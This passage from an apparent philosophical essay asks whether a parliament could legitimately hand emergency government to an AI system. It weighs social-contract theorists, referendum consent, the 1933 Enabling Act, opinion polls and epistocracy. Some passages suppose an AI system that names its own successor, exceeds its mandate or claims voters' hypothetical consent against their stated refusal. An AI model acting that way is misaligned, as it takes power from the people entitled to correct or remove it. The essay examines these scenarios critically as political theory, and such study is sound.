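Locke argues in section 135 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can transfer more power than he has. A legislature has only the combined power that its members' fellow citizens gave it, and none of them has absolute, arbitrary power over his own life or over another person's life and property. People therefore can't give such power to a parliament, and a parliament can't pass it on to an AI system. The argument also blocks Grotius's first step, because it makes a contract of slavery void. Locke's premise is partly religious,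 since he thought that people belong to the God who made them. A secular reader needs another reason to deny that people may give others absolute power over their lives.

Locke has a second argument, in section 141, that doesn't depend on this premise. The people authorised the legislature to make laws, not to make legislators, so it cannot transfer lawmaking to anyone else. Modern legal systems are much more permissive, but taken strictly, Locke's rule restricts even a revocable handover. Parliament could decide that hospitals come before harvests and let the AI system work out which towns lose power on a given day, but it could not let the system choose the priority. A direct popular vote would not make a permanent handover legitimate either, because Locke thinks the people always keep the right to remove a legislature that betrays their trust.

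Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), similarly separates the will that makes laws from the force that carries them out. A government has only a commission to carry out the laws, and the people can limit, change or recover this power "at pleasure". An officer of the people may therefore cut off three towns, which is a particular act, but only the people can make a general rule about hospitals and harvests, because that is a law. Rousseau requires them to ratify every law in person, and he mocks the English for believing themselves free when they are free only during elections. By that standard, the invented parliament could not pass even the revocable bill on its own authority. It could not pass a fuel tax either, so anyone who uses this argument against the bill must accept that it also applies to nearly all modern legislation.

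His objections to the permanent version don't depend on that standard. In *Slavery*, a chapter of the same book, he replies to Grotius that a slave at least sells himself for his keep, whereas a king gets his keep from his subjects. The AI system would likewise feed people with grain that they had grown. Its defenders could answer that the grain still has to reach the people who need it, and that the system provides the coordination. That is a real service, but it doesn't explain why people should owe the system permanent obedience in return.

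Rousseau then argues that to renounce liberty is to renounce being human, because the acts of a person without freedom of will have no moral character. He adds that an agreement giving one side absolute authority and the other unlimited obedience creates no obligation. In a later chapter, *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, he says that a people may want what its ruler wants today but cannot undertake to want whatever he wants tomorrow, and that it stops being a people if it promises simply to obey.

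This conclusion opposes Hobbes, who thinks that people without a common representative are only a crowd and so lose little by submitting to one. Rousseau thinks that citizens are a people before they appoint anybody, so they have something to lose. The invented country looks more like Rousseau's case, because its citizens have a parliament and can still act together, however badly. If its institutions had collapsed and armed gangs held the warehouses, Hobbes's description would fit better.

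In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues against letting people sell themselves into slavery, without appealing to God or a common will. He thinks society should usually respect a person's voluntary choices about his own life, partly because choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill accepts that life constantly requires people to limit their freedom, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he excuses a temporary dictatorship in extreme need if the dictator uses it to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom.

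Mill was writing about one person's contract, so applying his argument to a people requires the same doubtful step from individual to people that Grotius took. The permanent bill also falls short of slavery, since citizens could still marry, worship and publish as they liked. But it is close enough for Mill's objection to apply, because a system that controls food and movement can make most other freedoms very hard to use, and citizens could not change the agreement if experience showed it was a mistake.

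| Thinker | Revocable version | Permanent version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grotius | Permits it, with parliament still sovereign | Permits it, and counts famine as a good reason |
| Hobbes | Permits it, with the system as parliament's minister | Permits it only if parliament renounces sovereignty altogether |
| Locke | Permits it if parliament keeps the power to make laws | Rejects it, because nobody has absolute power to give |
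| Rousseau | Permits it for carrying out laws that the people have ratified | Rejects it, because a people cannot promise simply to obey |
| Mill | Permits it if it helps to restore ordinary freedom | Rejects it, because it defeats the purpose of free choice |

### Chung and Schiff's five-theory test

Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare five theorists more systematically, but their subject is how governments use and regulate AI now, in areas such as welfare, policing and immigration. The theorists are Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and Nozick defended a minimal state that enforces rights and voluntary agreements.

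For each theorist, the paper describes three forms of legitimacy: procedural (based on following rules), moral-substantive (based on ethical standards) and recognitional (based on whether people acknowledge a right to govern). It also describes three forms of consent for each: explicit, tacit (implied by conduct) and hypothetical (what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions). It concludes that present practice falls short by the standards of all five theories, and that no single theory can deal with AI's opacity, global reach and private ownership.

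Chung and Schiff's remedy combines one principle from each theorist. A named authority should be legally responsible for every public AI system (Hobbes), decisions that affect rights should be reversible (Locke), citizens should help to design the systems (Rousseau), auditors should test the outputs for fairness (Rawls), and people should keep practical alternatives to using the systems (Nozick). Some of this applies well to the bill. Locke thought people could show tacit consent by using what a government provides, provided that they were free to leave. Chung and Schiff point out that this freedom means little when nobody can manage without the system. A family in the invented country therefore doesn't show consent by eating its ration.

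Comparing several theories helps because a writer who uses only one can pick whichever gives the desired answer. But Chung and Schiff interpret texts and illustrate their points with selected or imagined cases rather than sampling AI systems, so they can't show how common the deficits are. Another problem is that they at first define legitimacy as citizens' belief that an authority is justified, and propose to track it with surveys, which would measure public acceptance.

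The paper's reading of Hobbes is its most doubtful part. It refers to "Hobbesian accountability", yet Hobbes holds that subjects may neither accuse nor punish their sovereign, and he clearly makes the subjects responsible for what the sovereign does. The paper also makes a smaller error with Locke. It cites section 119 of the *Second Treatise*, on tacit consent, for words that closely match section 95, on how people first leave their natural freedom.

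The combined model also leaves out the points on which the theorists contradict each other. In the paper's comparison, Hobbes's subjects authorise their sovereign permanently, while Locke's citizens can withdraw their consent. Taking responsibility from Hobbes and reversibility from Locke doesn't settle which of them is right about a permanent mandate, and Chung and Schiff don't claim that it does. They treat AI systems as "structural mediators" of political power and leave to later work the possibility that an AI system could be an actor in the contract.

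### Whether it matters that the recipient is a machine

Hobbes's theory of sovereignty is the easiest to extend to a machine. His sovereign makes no promise to its subjects, so an AI system could hold the position even if it couldn't make a covenant. He also calls the sovereign an "artificial person", but this gives less support than it seems to, because he means someone who represents others and assumes that the representative is a man or an assembly. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, where he defines the term, he allows that a hospital or a bridge can have a human representative, such as an overseer, but can't authorise one. That limit alone doesn't exclude an AI system, because the citizens would do the authorising. It is still uncertain whether a machine can represent people, or whether its orders are really the acts of whoever runs it.

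Hobbes's remarks about idols suggest who would rule if a people handed its government to an AI system. Pagan gods held property and rights, but officers appointed by the state acted in their names, with the state's authority. If the company that built the system can change its goals or switch it off, the company is in the position of those officers, and the people have surrendered to the company. Human beings keep a large part of sovereignty if they choose each new version of the system. If the system chooses its own replacement, it has the right to name its successor, which Hobbes gives to absolute monarchs and which Goertzel's Nanny would exercise when it ceded the world to a more intelligent AI.

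One of Hobbes's reasons for trusting a monarch doesn't apply to an AI system. He thought a king's private interest matched the public interest, since no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. An AI system might depend on power stations and spare parts, but it wouldn't depend on whether the villages had enough to eat. Its designers would have to build in the concern for subjects that Hobbes expected a king to have out of self-interest.

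Locke's theory offers less support for such a handover, because it treats government as a trust. A trustee owes duties to the people for whom it holds power, and it is unclear whether an AI system can owe duties to anyone. A thermostat keeps a room warm without having a duty to do so, and a far more capable system might likewise distribute grain faithfully without having a duty to. This hardly matters if the handover is revocable, since ministers remain the trustees and the system is their instrument, but a permanent handover may leave no trustee.

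Mei and Broyde (2025) similarly argue, in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, that algorithmic systems are technically tools but that governments use them to perform acts of rule, so the people subject to those acts must authorise them. They draw on early modern Reformed Protestant ideas of covenant, in which those who hold power must answer to the people they govern. Hobbes's covenant, by contrast, binds the subjects to one another but not the sovereign. Under their approach, representative communities could consent to a system, contest it or refuse it, and individuals could resist one that intruded on conscience. Mei and Broyde have American constitutional law in mind. In the invented country, a district council's right to refuse would protect people outvoted nationally, but it would be hard to honour on a shared grid, where one district's refusal to save power could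 black out its neighbours.

A future system that could owe duties and keep promises would weaken the objection about trust. It would not answer Rousseau's objection, because he denies that anyone, human or not, can will on a people's behalf. He also thought that nothing could guarantee that a ruler's will would match the common good, and that any match would be luck. Researchers working to align AI systems with human goals are trying to provide such a guarantee. If they succeeded completely, the system's goals for the people might exactly match what they want for themselves today, but the people would still need to be able to change their minds.

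### Whether a free people may bind itself for ever

Defenders of a permanent handover can also appeal to freedom. A person who can't make a binding promise is less free, since nobody will lend to a borrower who may cancel the debt. States bind themselves too, by treaties and constitutions. A mandate that parliament can end on any day might even fail for that reason, since every party will threaten to end it when a ration hurts its own voters. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. On this view, forbidding a people's considered choice because it is bad for them treats adults as children.

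The argument about threats is a good reason to make a mandate hard to end, for example by allowing only a two-thirds majority to withdraw it early, but it doesn't require making the mandate impossible to end. Nozick's principle covers only the person who signs. Applied consistently, it would require all ten million citizens to agree, and it would still give them no authority over anyone born later.

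Grotius's argument doesn't resolve this last problem. Rousseau replies in *Slavery* that even if each man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. Locke likewise denies that a parent can bind children by any agreement. If 100,000 people in the invented country reach voting age each year, after twenty years two million will have reached adulthood under a government they had no part in choosing and can't remove. The first voters claimed a right to decide how to be governed, and being born earlier doesn't entitle them to take that right away from everyone who comes later.

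The permanent bill would take away later generations' authority to respond to what they inherit. A defender can object that every generation inherits things it never chose, including borders, debts and constitutions that are hard to amend, and that nobody could build anything that lasted if the unborn had to agree. But people can renegotiate a debt they inherit, or at least organise to replace a bad constitution. A constitution that protects elections for ever also binds later voters, but to a procedure that lets them go on governing.

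The harder objection is that without the handover there may be few later citizens to complain. A child might well prefer life under an unremovable AI system to death in a famine. *Slavery* contains part of a reply, because Rousseau lets parents set conditions for the preservation and well-being of children too young to decide. That could justify severe rationing, and perhaps a mandate lasting many years. It could justify an irrevocable mandate only if the children would die under a revocable one, which is a much stronger claim than that they would die without the system's help. Rousseau would also accept a government that every generation could accept or reject, but a bill on those terms would no longer be the permanent version.

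## Whether a vote taken in an emergency counts as consent

Suppose the invented parliament holds a referendum on the 180-day bill during the blackouts. Turnout is 70%, 62% of the voters say yes, and the government announces that the people have consented. Because the mandate is temporary, the objections to giving away self-government permanently have less force, but the government still has to show that the vote was consent.

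To give valid consent, a person must usually agree voluntarily, know enough about what she is agreeing to, have a real alternative, and have the standing to consent. Standing means that the thing is hers to permit. For example, a tenant can let a plumber into her own flat but not into her neighbour's.

### Testing the referendum

Hunger alone doesn't make a vote involuntary. A man with a burst appendix can consent to surgery even though he would die without it, because the pressure comes from his illness and not from the surgeon. Hungry voters can likewise consent to handing the government to an AI system, unless the people who want a yes vote caused the hunger or use it as a threat. If a minister hinted that districts voting no would get their grain last, the vote in those districts would not count as consent. Hobbes would disagree, since he thought a promise of ransom to a thief could be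 binding, but his view makes it hard to distinguish consent from giving in to a threat.

Even people who freely accept a rescue may not owe everything the rescuer demanded. In an English case of 1903, the master of a tug offered a ship in danger "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The court refused to enforce the price and awarded £200. Similarly, voters in a blackout might consent to an AI system running the grid but not be bound by every clause of the bill. Their need for electricity doesn't explain why they would agree to let parliament renew the mandate without asking them again.

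Adequate information is harder to provide. Voters don't have to understand the software, just as patients don't have to understand pharmacology. But voters should know the system's goals, who can cancel its orders, how its mandate ends and how likely it is to exceed that mandate. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that likelihood. People can consent to an unknown risk if they are told it is unknown, as volunteers in drug trials do. But those volunteers can leave the trial at any time, while a citizen of the invented country could not opt out of the AI's government.

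Whether voters have a real alternative depends on what happens if they say no. If parliament has no other plan, a yes vote shows only that people prefer the AI system to starvation. Parliament could put the best rival plan, perhaps a human emergency cabinet advised by the system, on the same ballot. This would take only a little more preparation time, because supporters of the bill should already have examined the rival plan to show that nothing milder would work.

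Standing is the hardest condition for the referendum to meet, because a voter can consent only for herself, and most of the people who would live under the system didn't vote for it.

### What binds everyone else

A 62% majority on a 70% turnout is 43.4% of the electorate. If 8 million of the country's ten million people can vote, the result looks like this:

| Group | People | Share of population |
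| --- | --- | --- |
| Voted yes | 3.47 million | 34.7% |
| Voted no | 2.13 million | 21.3% |
| Could vote but didn't | 2.40 million | 24.0% |
| Children and others without a vote | 2.00 million | 20.0% |

A stricter threshold would improve these figures somewhat. At the same turnout, yes votes would have to make up 71.4% of the total to equal half the electorate, which is more than a two-thirds rule requires. But any threshold below unanimity would still allow the proposal to pass without the consent of those who voted no.

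Locke thought that people who join a political society agree to accept the decisions of its majority. Since hardly anyone can remember joining one, his argument depends on tacit consent, which people are supposed to give by staying in the country. David Hume attacked this idea in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wage has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying aboard does not show that the man accepts the captain's authority. The bill would leave people with even less choice, because a system that controlled movement and fuel would also decide who could leave.

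The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that silence can express consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he gives the example of a chairman who announces a new time for the next meeting and asks for objections. The silence that follows counts as agreement because the members know what he is asking, have time to object, can do so easily and won't suffer badly if they do. Living in a country meets few of these conditions. Simmons concludes that few people have consented to any state, although they may have other good reasons to obey many of its laws.

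The 2.4 million people who stayed at home are in much the same position as Hume's peasant. Some were indifferent, but others had no fuel to reach a polling station or didn't know that the government would treat their absence as agreement. Herbert Spencer mocked this kind of reasoning in *Social Statics* (1851). By this reasoning, a citizen consents to a government if he votes for it. He also consents if he votes against it, because he took part, and if he doesn't vote, because he made no protest. But a citizen's choice can't show consent if every option open to him would have been counted as consent.

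Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that this standard would condemn every existing government, so consent probably isn't what makes ordinary laws binding. A better defence of majority rule is that people who disagree need some way to reach a decision, and counting votes gives each of them the same say. Those who lose can try to reverse the result later, which is partly why a fuel tax can bind people who voted against it.

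The referendum has some of this authority too. But if nobody can cancel the system's orders for 180 days, the 2.13 million people who voted no have no ordinary way to change the decision they opposed, no matter how many others come to agree with them. Their complaint would be much weaker if parliament could end the mandate on any day.

Children need a different argument because they don't vote, even on ordinary matters such as taxes. A government could appeal to Rousseau's point that parents may decide what a young child's well-being requires. The defence would then depend on whether the rationing was good for the children, not on how many adults had voted yes.

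### The Enabling Act of 1933

On 23 March 1933, Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, gave the cabinet power to make laws. Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for less than two months. After fire damaged the Reichstag building in February, an emergency decree had suspended basic rights, and the police had begun arresting Hitler's opponents. His Nazi party and its conservative allies won a narrow majority in the election of 5 March. That was enough to govern, but the law giving the cabinet its new power would change the constitution and so needed two-thirds of the votes.

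The Bundestag's fact sheet *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* describes how Hitler's government got the votes for the Enabling Act. The government annulled the seats of all 81 Communist deputies. Hitler and his interior minister also needed the Catholic Centre Party, so they disguised the bill as an economic measure. They promised to protect basic rights and the churches, and to let a parliamentary committee supervise the new laws, but they broke most of these promises.

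Twenty-six Social Democrats were in prison or had fled by the day of the Enabling Act vote, and Nazis threatened the 94 who came, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2023), the party's parliamentary group. Armed members of the SA and SS surrounded the opera house where the vote took place, and Hitler offered the deputies a choice "between war or peace", according to Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act*. All 94 Social Democrats voted no, and the other 444 deputies present voted yes.

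The 444 votes in favour were more than two-thirds of the Reichstag's 647 members, so the two-thirds majority would have held even if every absent deputy had attended and voted no. The Bundestag notes that scholars still dispute whether the procedure was constitutional. But even a flawless procedure would not have made the vote count as consent, because the deputies voted under threat and the Centre Party relied on false promises.

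The Act even contained safeguards. *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, a translation in German History in Documents and Images, shows that it would lapse on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another cabinet replaced Hitler's. The cabinet's laws could depart from the constitution but could not affect the institutions of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, which represented the German states. Less than a year later the government abolished the Reichsrat, using wider powers that the Reichstag had granted it two weeks before. The regime renewed the Act in 1937, 1939 and 1943, and the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

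The Reichstag met only 19 more times and passed seven laws, while the government enacted 986, according to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*. By November 1933 voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates. The list received 92% of all votes cast, which is hardly evidence of consent when voters had no other candidates to choose.

Parliaments can sometimes lend their powers freely in an emergency. The Bundestag's *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), a study by its research service, lists eleven enabling acts before the Nazis' Act of 1933. Only 24 deputies voted against the one passed in October 1923, during the hyperinflation crisis. The study finds that deputies debated the acts of 1919 to 1927 in free and democratic conditions. It also argues that the Nazis gave their Act a time limit partly to make it look like the earlier ones. A sunset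 clause in the invented country's bill could therefore reassure people without protecting them.

The German vote of 1933 shows that a large majority, a lawful-looking procedure and an expiry date can all be present without free consent, so the invented government can't prove consent by pointing to them. But that vote differs from the referendum in several ways. In 1933 deputies voted rather than the German people. The men asking for power commanded the armed men outside, and the emergency was largely a pretext for a dictatorship they already wanted. The invented country has a real shortage of food and electricity, and its voters may be safe at the polls. An AI system also has no party or storm troopers of its own, although the ministers or company behind it might.

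### Agreeing in advance

People might avoid some of these problems by deciding before the emergency starts. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster uses this story to explain precommitment, in which a person acts now to make himself more likely to carry out a particular decision later. Ulysses isn't irrational, because he knows he will be irrational for a while and plans for it.

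If the invented country held its referendum three years before the grid fails, the vote would be much better evidence of consent than one taken after it fails. Voters would have food, time to read the bill and a chance to compare it with other plans. Nobody could write the rules to protect their own town, because nobody would know which towns the system would later cut off. The agreement could specify who declares the emergency, what evidence they need, which powers the system gets and how parliament takes them back.

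Ulysses also knew what danger he faced, because the sorceress Circe had described the Sirens to him. Voters would know much less about a grid failure three years away, and probably nothing about the AI system available by then. They might approve one model and get its successor. The rules could require a new vote whenever the system changed substantially, but this would bring back some of the delay the advance vote was meant to prevent.

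It also isn't obvious which temptation the country should resist. Supporters of the bill worry that panicking voters will refuse a handover that could save them, but such voters may be at least as likely to accept any ruler who promises food. A precommitment could guard against that by limiting what an emergency vote may grant, for example by banning any mandate that parliament can't revoke. A calm electorate has as much reason to set such limits as to promise a handover.

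Elster later doubted that the story of Ulysses applied to whole societies. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argues that constitutions often bind other people, such as political opponents or later generations, rather than the people who write them. A majority that votes for an emergency plan also binds people who voted against it or were too young to vote, whereas Ulysses bound only himself. His crew had wax in their ears to block out the Sirens' song, but the officials who are supposed to enforce a society's rules live through the same emergency as everyone else and may want to break them.

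Precommitment is still useful despite these doubts, but it is less like a personal promise. An advance vote can be more voluntary and better informed than an emergency vote. It does not show consent from people who never agreed, and it becomes weaker evidence of the public's consent each year as new voters replace old ones.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to skip the vote and consider what people would agree to under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, applies an idea of this kind to machines. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his "volition".

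He proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. It wouldn't just count how many people held each wish, because a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future.

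Yudkowsky identifies three problems. "Spread" means the AI can't predict what a person would want, and "muddle" means the person's wishes contradict one another. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. The procedure is only a starting point, because people's extrapolated wishes could replace it or switch it off. Yudkowsky was still revising the theory when he published it, and said he might abandon it within a year.

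He presents the idea as a goal for a powerful AI and doesn't claim it would count as people's consent. But supporters of a handover could easily use it that way. Suppose the system in the invented country calculates that the 2.13 million people who voted no would have voted yes if they had understood how close the grid was to collapse. The government might then claim that nearly everyone agreed.

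In a 1973 essay on Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines owning a painting whose value he doesn't know. On Monday he would have sold it for $100 if asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable, and it would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Yudkowsky's procedure assumes that people know more than they do, whereas Dworkin would have sold the painting when he knew less. The objection still applies, because a woman who would have accepted a job if she had known that the office was pleasant has not accepted it.

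In an emergency, doctors can operate on an unconscious patient because she would probably agree and nobody can ask her. If she wakes up and refuses, they can't overrule her by explaining what a better-informed version of her would say. Defenders can point to this as a good use of hypothetical consent, but it doesn't apply to the voters in the invented country, who can be asked and many of whom have already refused.

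Yudkowsky accepts much of this in dealings between people. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He makes an exception for a powerful AI, partly because it could do great harm by obeying a foolish wish to the letter. Whether that exception is reasonable depends on how accurately the AI can predict people's wishes, which the public would have little way to check. Goertzel's rule about what a strong majority would oppose has the same weakness.

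People may also want different things however much they learn. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. Educating them until they wanted the same things might turn the hunter into someone he wouldn't recognise. The resulting decision could still be wise, but it would be odd to call it his.

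Hypothetical consent can still help in judging a plan. If informed people would reject the plan under fair conditions, that is a strong reason not to impose it, while their acceptance would be some evidence that it is fair. Dworkin allowed that an imagined agreement could help show that principles were fair for reasons other than the agreement itself. An AI system might therefore use something like Yudkowsky's procedure to choose its aims, but its authority would have to come from somewhere else.

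As Lechterman describes it, the physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a personal bot, trained on her own inputs, that would negotiate laws with other people's bots. The bot's approval of a law would resemble a proxy vote if she had appointed the bot and could reject its decisions. Otherwise, it would only be a prediction of her vote. Lechterman warns that people's online behaviour often reveals their vices better than their values, so a bot trained on it might predict poorly.

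### What surveys show

A government that lacked a convincing vote might cite opinion polls. The 51% support among Europeans that Lechterman mentions comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*. The researchers asked people how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and handing the freed seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". People could answer that they were strongly or somewhat in favour, or strongly or somewhat against.

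The survey question is worded as if the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which is the main claim a sceptic would dispute. It also does not cover an emergency or a handover of the whole government. IE University nonetheless announced the result under a headline about replacing members of parliament with robots.

In January 2021, the university surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. They belonged to online panels and were representative by age and sex. If the sample was split about evenly, roughly 250 people answered in each country, so each national figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even in a random sample. The European average would have a margin of about two points, so the survey can't establish that most Europeans were in favour.

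The differences between countries are too large to be due to chance. Support was 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy but only 31% in the United Kingdom. In China it was 75%, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Young adults were more supportive than older ones, and more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour. Yet when IE University asked the same panels whether an AI or a human should decide on their welfare payments, only 30% of Europeans chose the AI. Having fewer politicians may appeal to people more than having a machine decide their own case.

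An earlier IE University poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries found that a quarter would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions (Bischof, 2019). The 51% in the later poll doesn't show that support doubled in two years, because the two polls used different questions and covered different countries.

Both polls are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and few respondents had ever talked to a capable AI system. Respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's more recent surveys had far more experience of chatbots, yet in the ninth round hardly anyone wanted an AI to decide for their community. Greater familiarity with AI evidently doesn't guarantee that people will want it to govern them.

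Even a perfect opinion poll wouldn't amount to consent. Approval is an attitude, whereas consent is an act that gives someone permission they didn't have before. A woman may be delighted that her neighbour repainted her fence even though she never allowed it, and a patient may consent to an operation he dreads. Someone who answers a survey is telling a researcher her opinion, usually about a vague proposal, and has no reason to think her answer will put anyone in power. If a government wants her permission, it has to show her the actual bill, tell her what her answer will do and let her say no.

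## Whether better decisions give an AI the right to rule

If neither votes nor polls supply the consent that the invented government wants, supporters of the bill can argue that the AI system may rule without consent because it would rule better than anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three things that governments usually claim: a justification for enforcing their orders, the power to create duties by giving orders, and a right to rule that their subjects must respect. Good results might well justify an AI system in enforcing a ration without giving it a right to rule.

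### Rule by those who know

Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, contains the classic argument that those who know best how to govern should rule. It describes a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate, and who dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. Plato would give power over cities to philosophers, after ten years of advanced mathematics, five of philosophy and fifteen in lesser offices. These guardians could not own land or houses or have families of their own, so they would have no private interests to serve.

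Like Plato's rulers, an AI system has no house or heirs, although the company that runs it may have shareholders. But Plato's rulers must also know what is good for the city. Skill at running a power grid is more like a navigator's skill, which passengers can rely on to reach a port while still choosing the port themselves.

The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern version, "epistocracy" or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that it would be wrong to punish a man if the jurors ignored the evidence or convicted him because they disliked his appearance. Voters also impose their decisions on other people by force, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to competent decisions from them too. In one of his schemes, everyone votes, takes a test of basic political knowledge and gives details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate what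 the same public would have chosen if it had been well informed.

A parliament that let people starve through ignorance might fail Brennan's test. That would be a reason to take power away from parliament, but supporters of the bill would still need a reason to give it to the AI system. Brennan relies on the same distinction in a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, where he discusses the charge that he thinks expertise is a sufficient reason for one person to hold power over others. He claims only that incompetence is a reason to deny people that power.

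### How an authority could earn obedience

Joseph Raz offers them one, which he calls the "service conception" of authority. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, as Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets it out, has five parts:

1. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, and an authority should base its orders mainly on those reasons.
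2. An authority is legitimate only if people comply better with their reasons by following its orders than by deciding for themselves.
3. Complying better must also matter more, on the question at hand, than deciding for oneself.
4. A legitimate order replaces the reasons that the authority has already considered, so people should not weigh those reasons again.
5. People must be able to know that the authority meets the second and third conditions.

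Raz adds that meeting these conditions is not always enough, because other moral considerations may count against an authority.

Food rationing fits the theory well. Suppose the invented country's warehouses hold 720,000 tonnes of grain, enough to give ten million people 400 grams a day for 180 days. If everyone takes 500 grams to be safe, the grain runs out on day 144. Each family has a reason not to starve its neighbours, but it can't work out a fair share without knowing the stocks and trusting other families to keep to theirs. If the AI system set the ration at 400 grams and people followed it, they would be doing what they already had reason to do. Few people would care more about choosing their own ration than about having food for the last five weeks.

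But this authority would be narrower than the bill requires. A midwife who knows that a patient needs more food than the system has allowed may do better by ignoring the order. Raz accepts that an authority can bind some people on some questions and not others, but the bill gives the system power over everyone in four domains. His test also compares following an order with deciding for oneself. A competent ministry that set the same ration could pass it too, so the test can explain why people should follow the ration but not why an AI system should set it instead of the ministry.

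It is also unclear how strictly people should obey the AI system. Quigley argues that they would do better to obey by habit, with exceptions for good reason, than to defer completely, as Raz describes. If the system sends a grain convoy over a bridge that the driver has just seen collapse, the driver should stop.

Suppose a dam is failing and there is fuel for one convoy, which can reach either a care home with 90 elderly residents or a school with 60 children. The system may predict better than anyone how long each journey will take and how many people would survive it. It still has to decide whether to save more people or the people with more of their lives ahead of them. If that question has a right answer, and the system finds it more reliably than people do, Raz's second condition could hold. The third condition is doubtful, because a community may have good reason to decide for itself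 whose lives come first, even if it decides slightly worse than the system would.

Placani argues that people may be unable to compare the value of acting better with the value of deciding for themselves, or to tell whether an authority has improved their conduct. These problems are minor for the grain, since everyone can see whether it lasts, but serious for the evacuation. She also objects that Raz's conditions give people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not to believe that it is. This objection seems weaker, because Raz can reply that meeting the conditions is what makes an authority legitimate. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his test fails to capture when a democracy is legitimate, so it may not be the right standard for governments in general.

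### Objections that a better ruler might escape

The American political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by the knowledgeable "guardianship" and criticised it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need to know what is good, know how to achieve it, and want to achieve it for everyone. Dahl doubted that anyone could find such people or keep them honest once they had power. His doubt rests partly on human failings such as greed and vanity, but an AI system without them could still have the wrong goals, as Goertzel's Nanny might.

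Dahl's other arguments would apply even to a ruler without those failings. He pointed out that a patient who follows her doctor's advice keeps final control, because she can refuse treatment or find another doctor. People under guardians have given up that control. He also denied that choosing between risks is a technical skill. Suppose one plan will certainly kill 100 people, while another has a 10% chance of killing 900. The second would kill 90 people on average, but that doesn't settle whether a country should accept a one-in-ten chance of a much larger disaster, and neither would more accurate probabilities from a better computer.

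Dahl also believed that people develop morally by governing themselves. They would lose this opportunity even under a perfect ruler. The loss over 180 days might be small compared with the harm of a famine, but over a lifetime it would be much greater.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, disputes the assumption that the knowledgeable few decide better. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that under certain conditions a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the individually best ones, because the best solvers often get stuck on the same solution. Suppose four delivery plans would feed 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the country. Two engineers with the same training can each improve the first two plans but not the third. A lorry driver can't improve the first two, but knows a mountain road that turns the third into the fourth.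 The two engineers together reach 80%, while an engineer and the driver reach 90%.

Landemore adds that nobody knows in advance whose knowledge a future problem will require, so it is safest to include everyone. Her argument assumes that people will recognise the better plan when somebody proposes it, which is reasonable for deliveries but much less so for the choice between the care home and the school. The psychological evidence is also mixed. *Fictional Mechanical Minds* (Capriati, 2025) cites research by Mercier and Sperber that supports the idea that people reason well together, but also Sunstein's finding that discussion can push groups towards more extreme positions.

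The theorem concerns the limits of any single problem solver, human or artificial. Even an excellent AI system would have something to learn from the driver, unless it always found the best plan. Running a thousand copies of it wouldn't help, because they would all get stuck on the same plan. Parliament could use several different systems, or ask drivers what they know. But asking them doesn't require giving them a vote, so as an objection to AI rule, Landemore's argument mainly supports consulting people. She could reply that rulers tend to stop listening when nobody can remove them. Human rulers are known to do this, and an AI system might or might not.

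### Why an expert is not yet a boss

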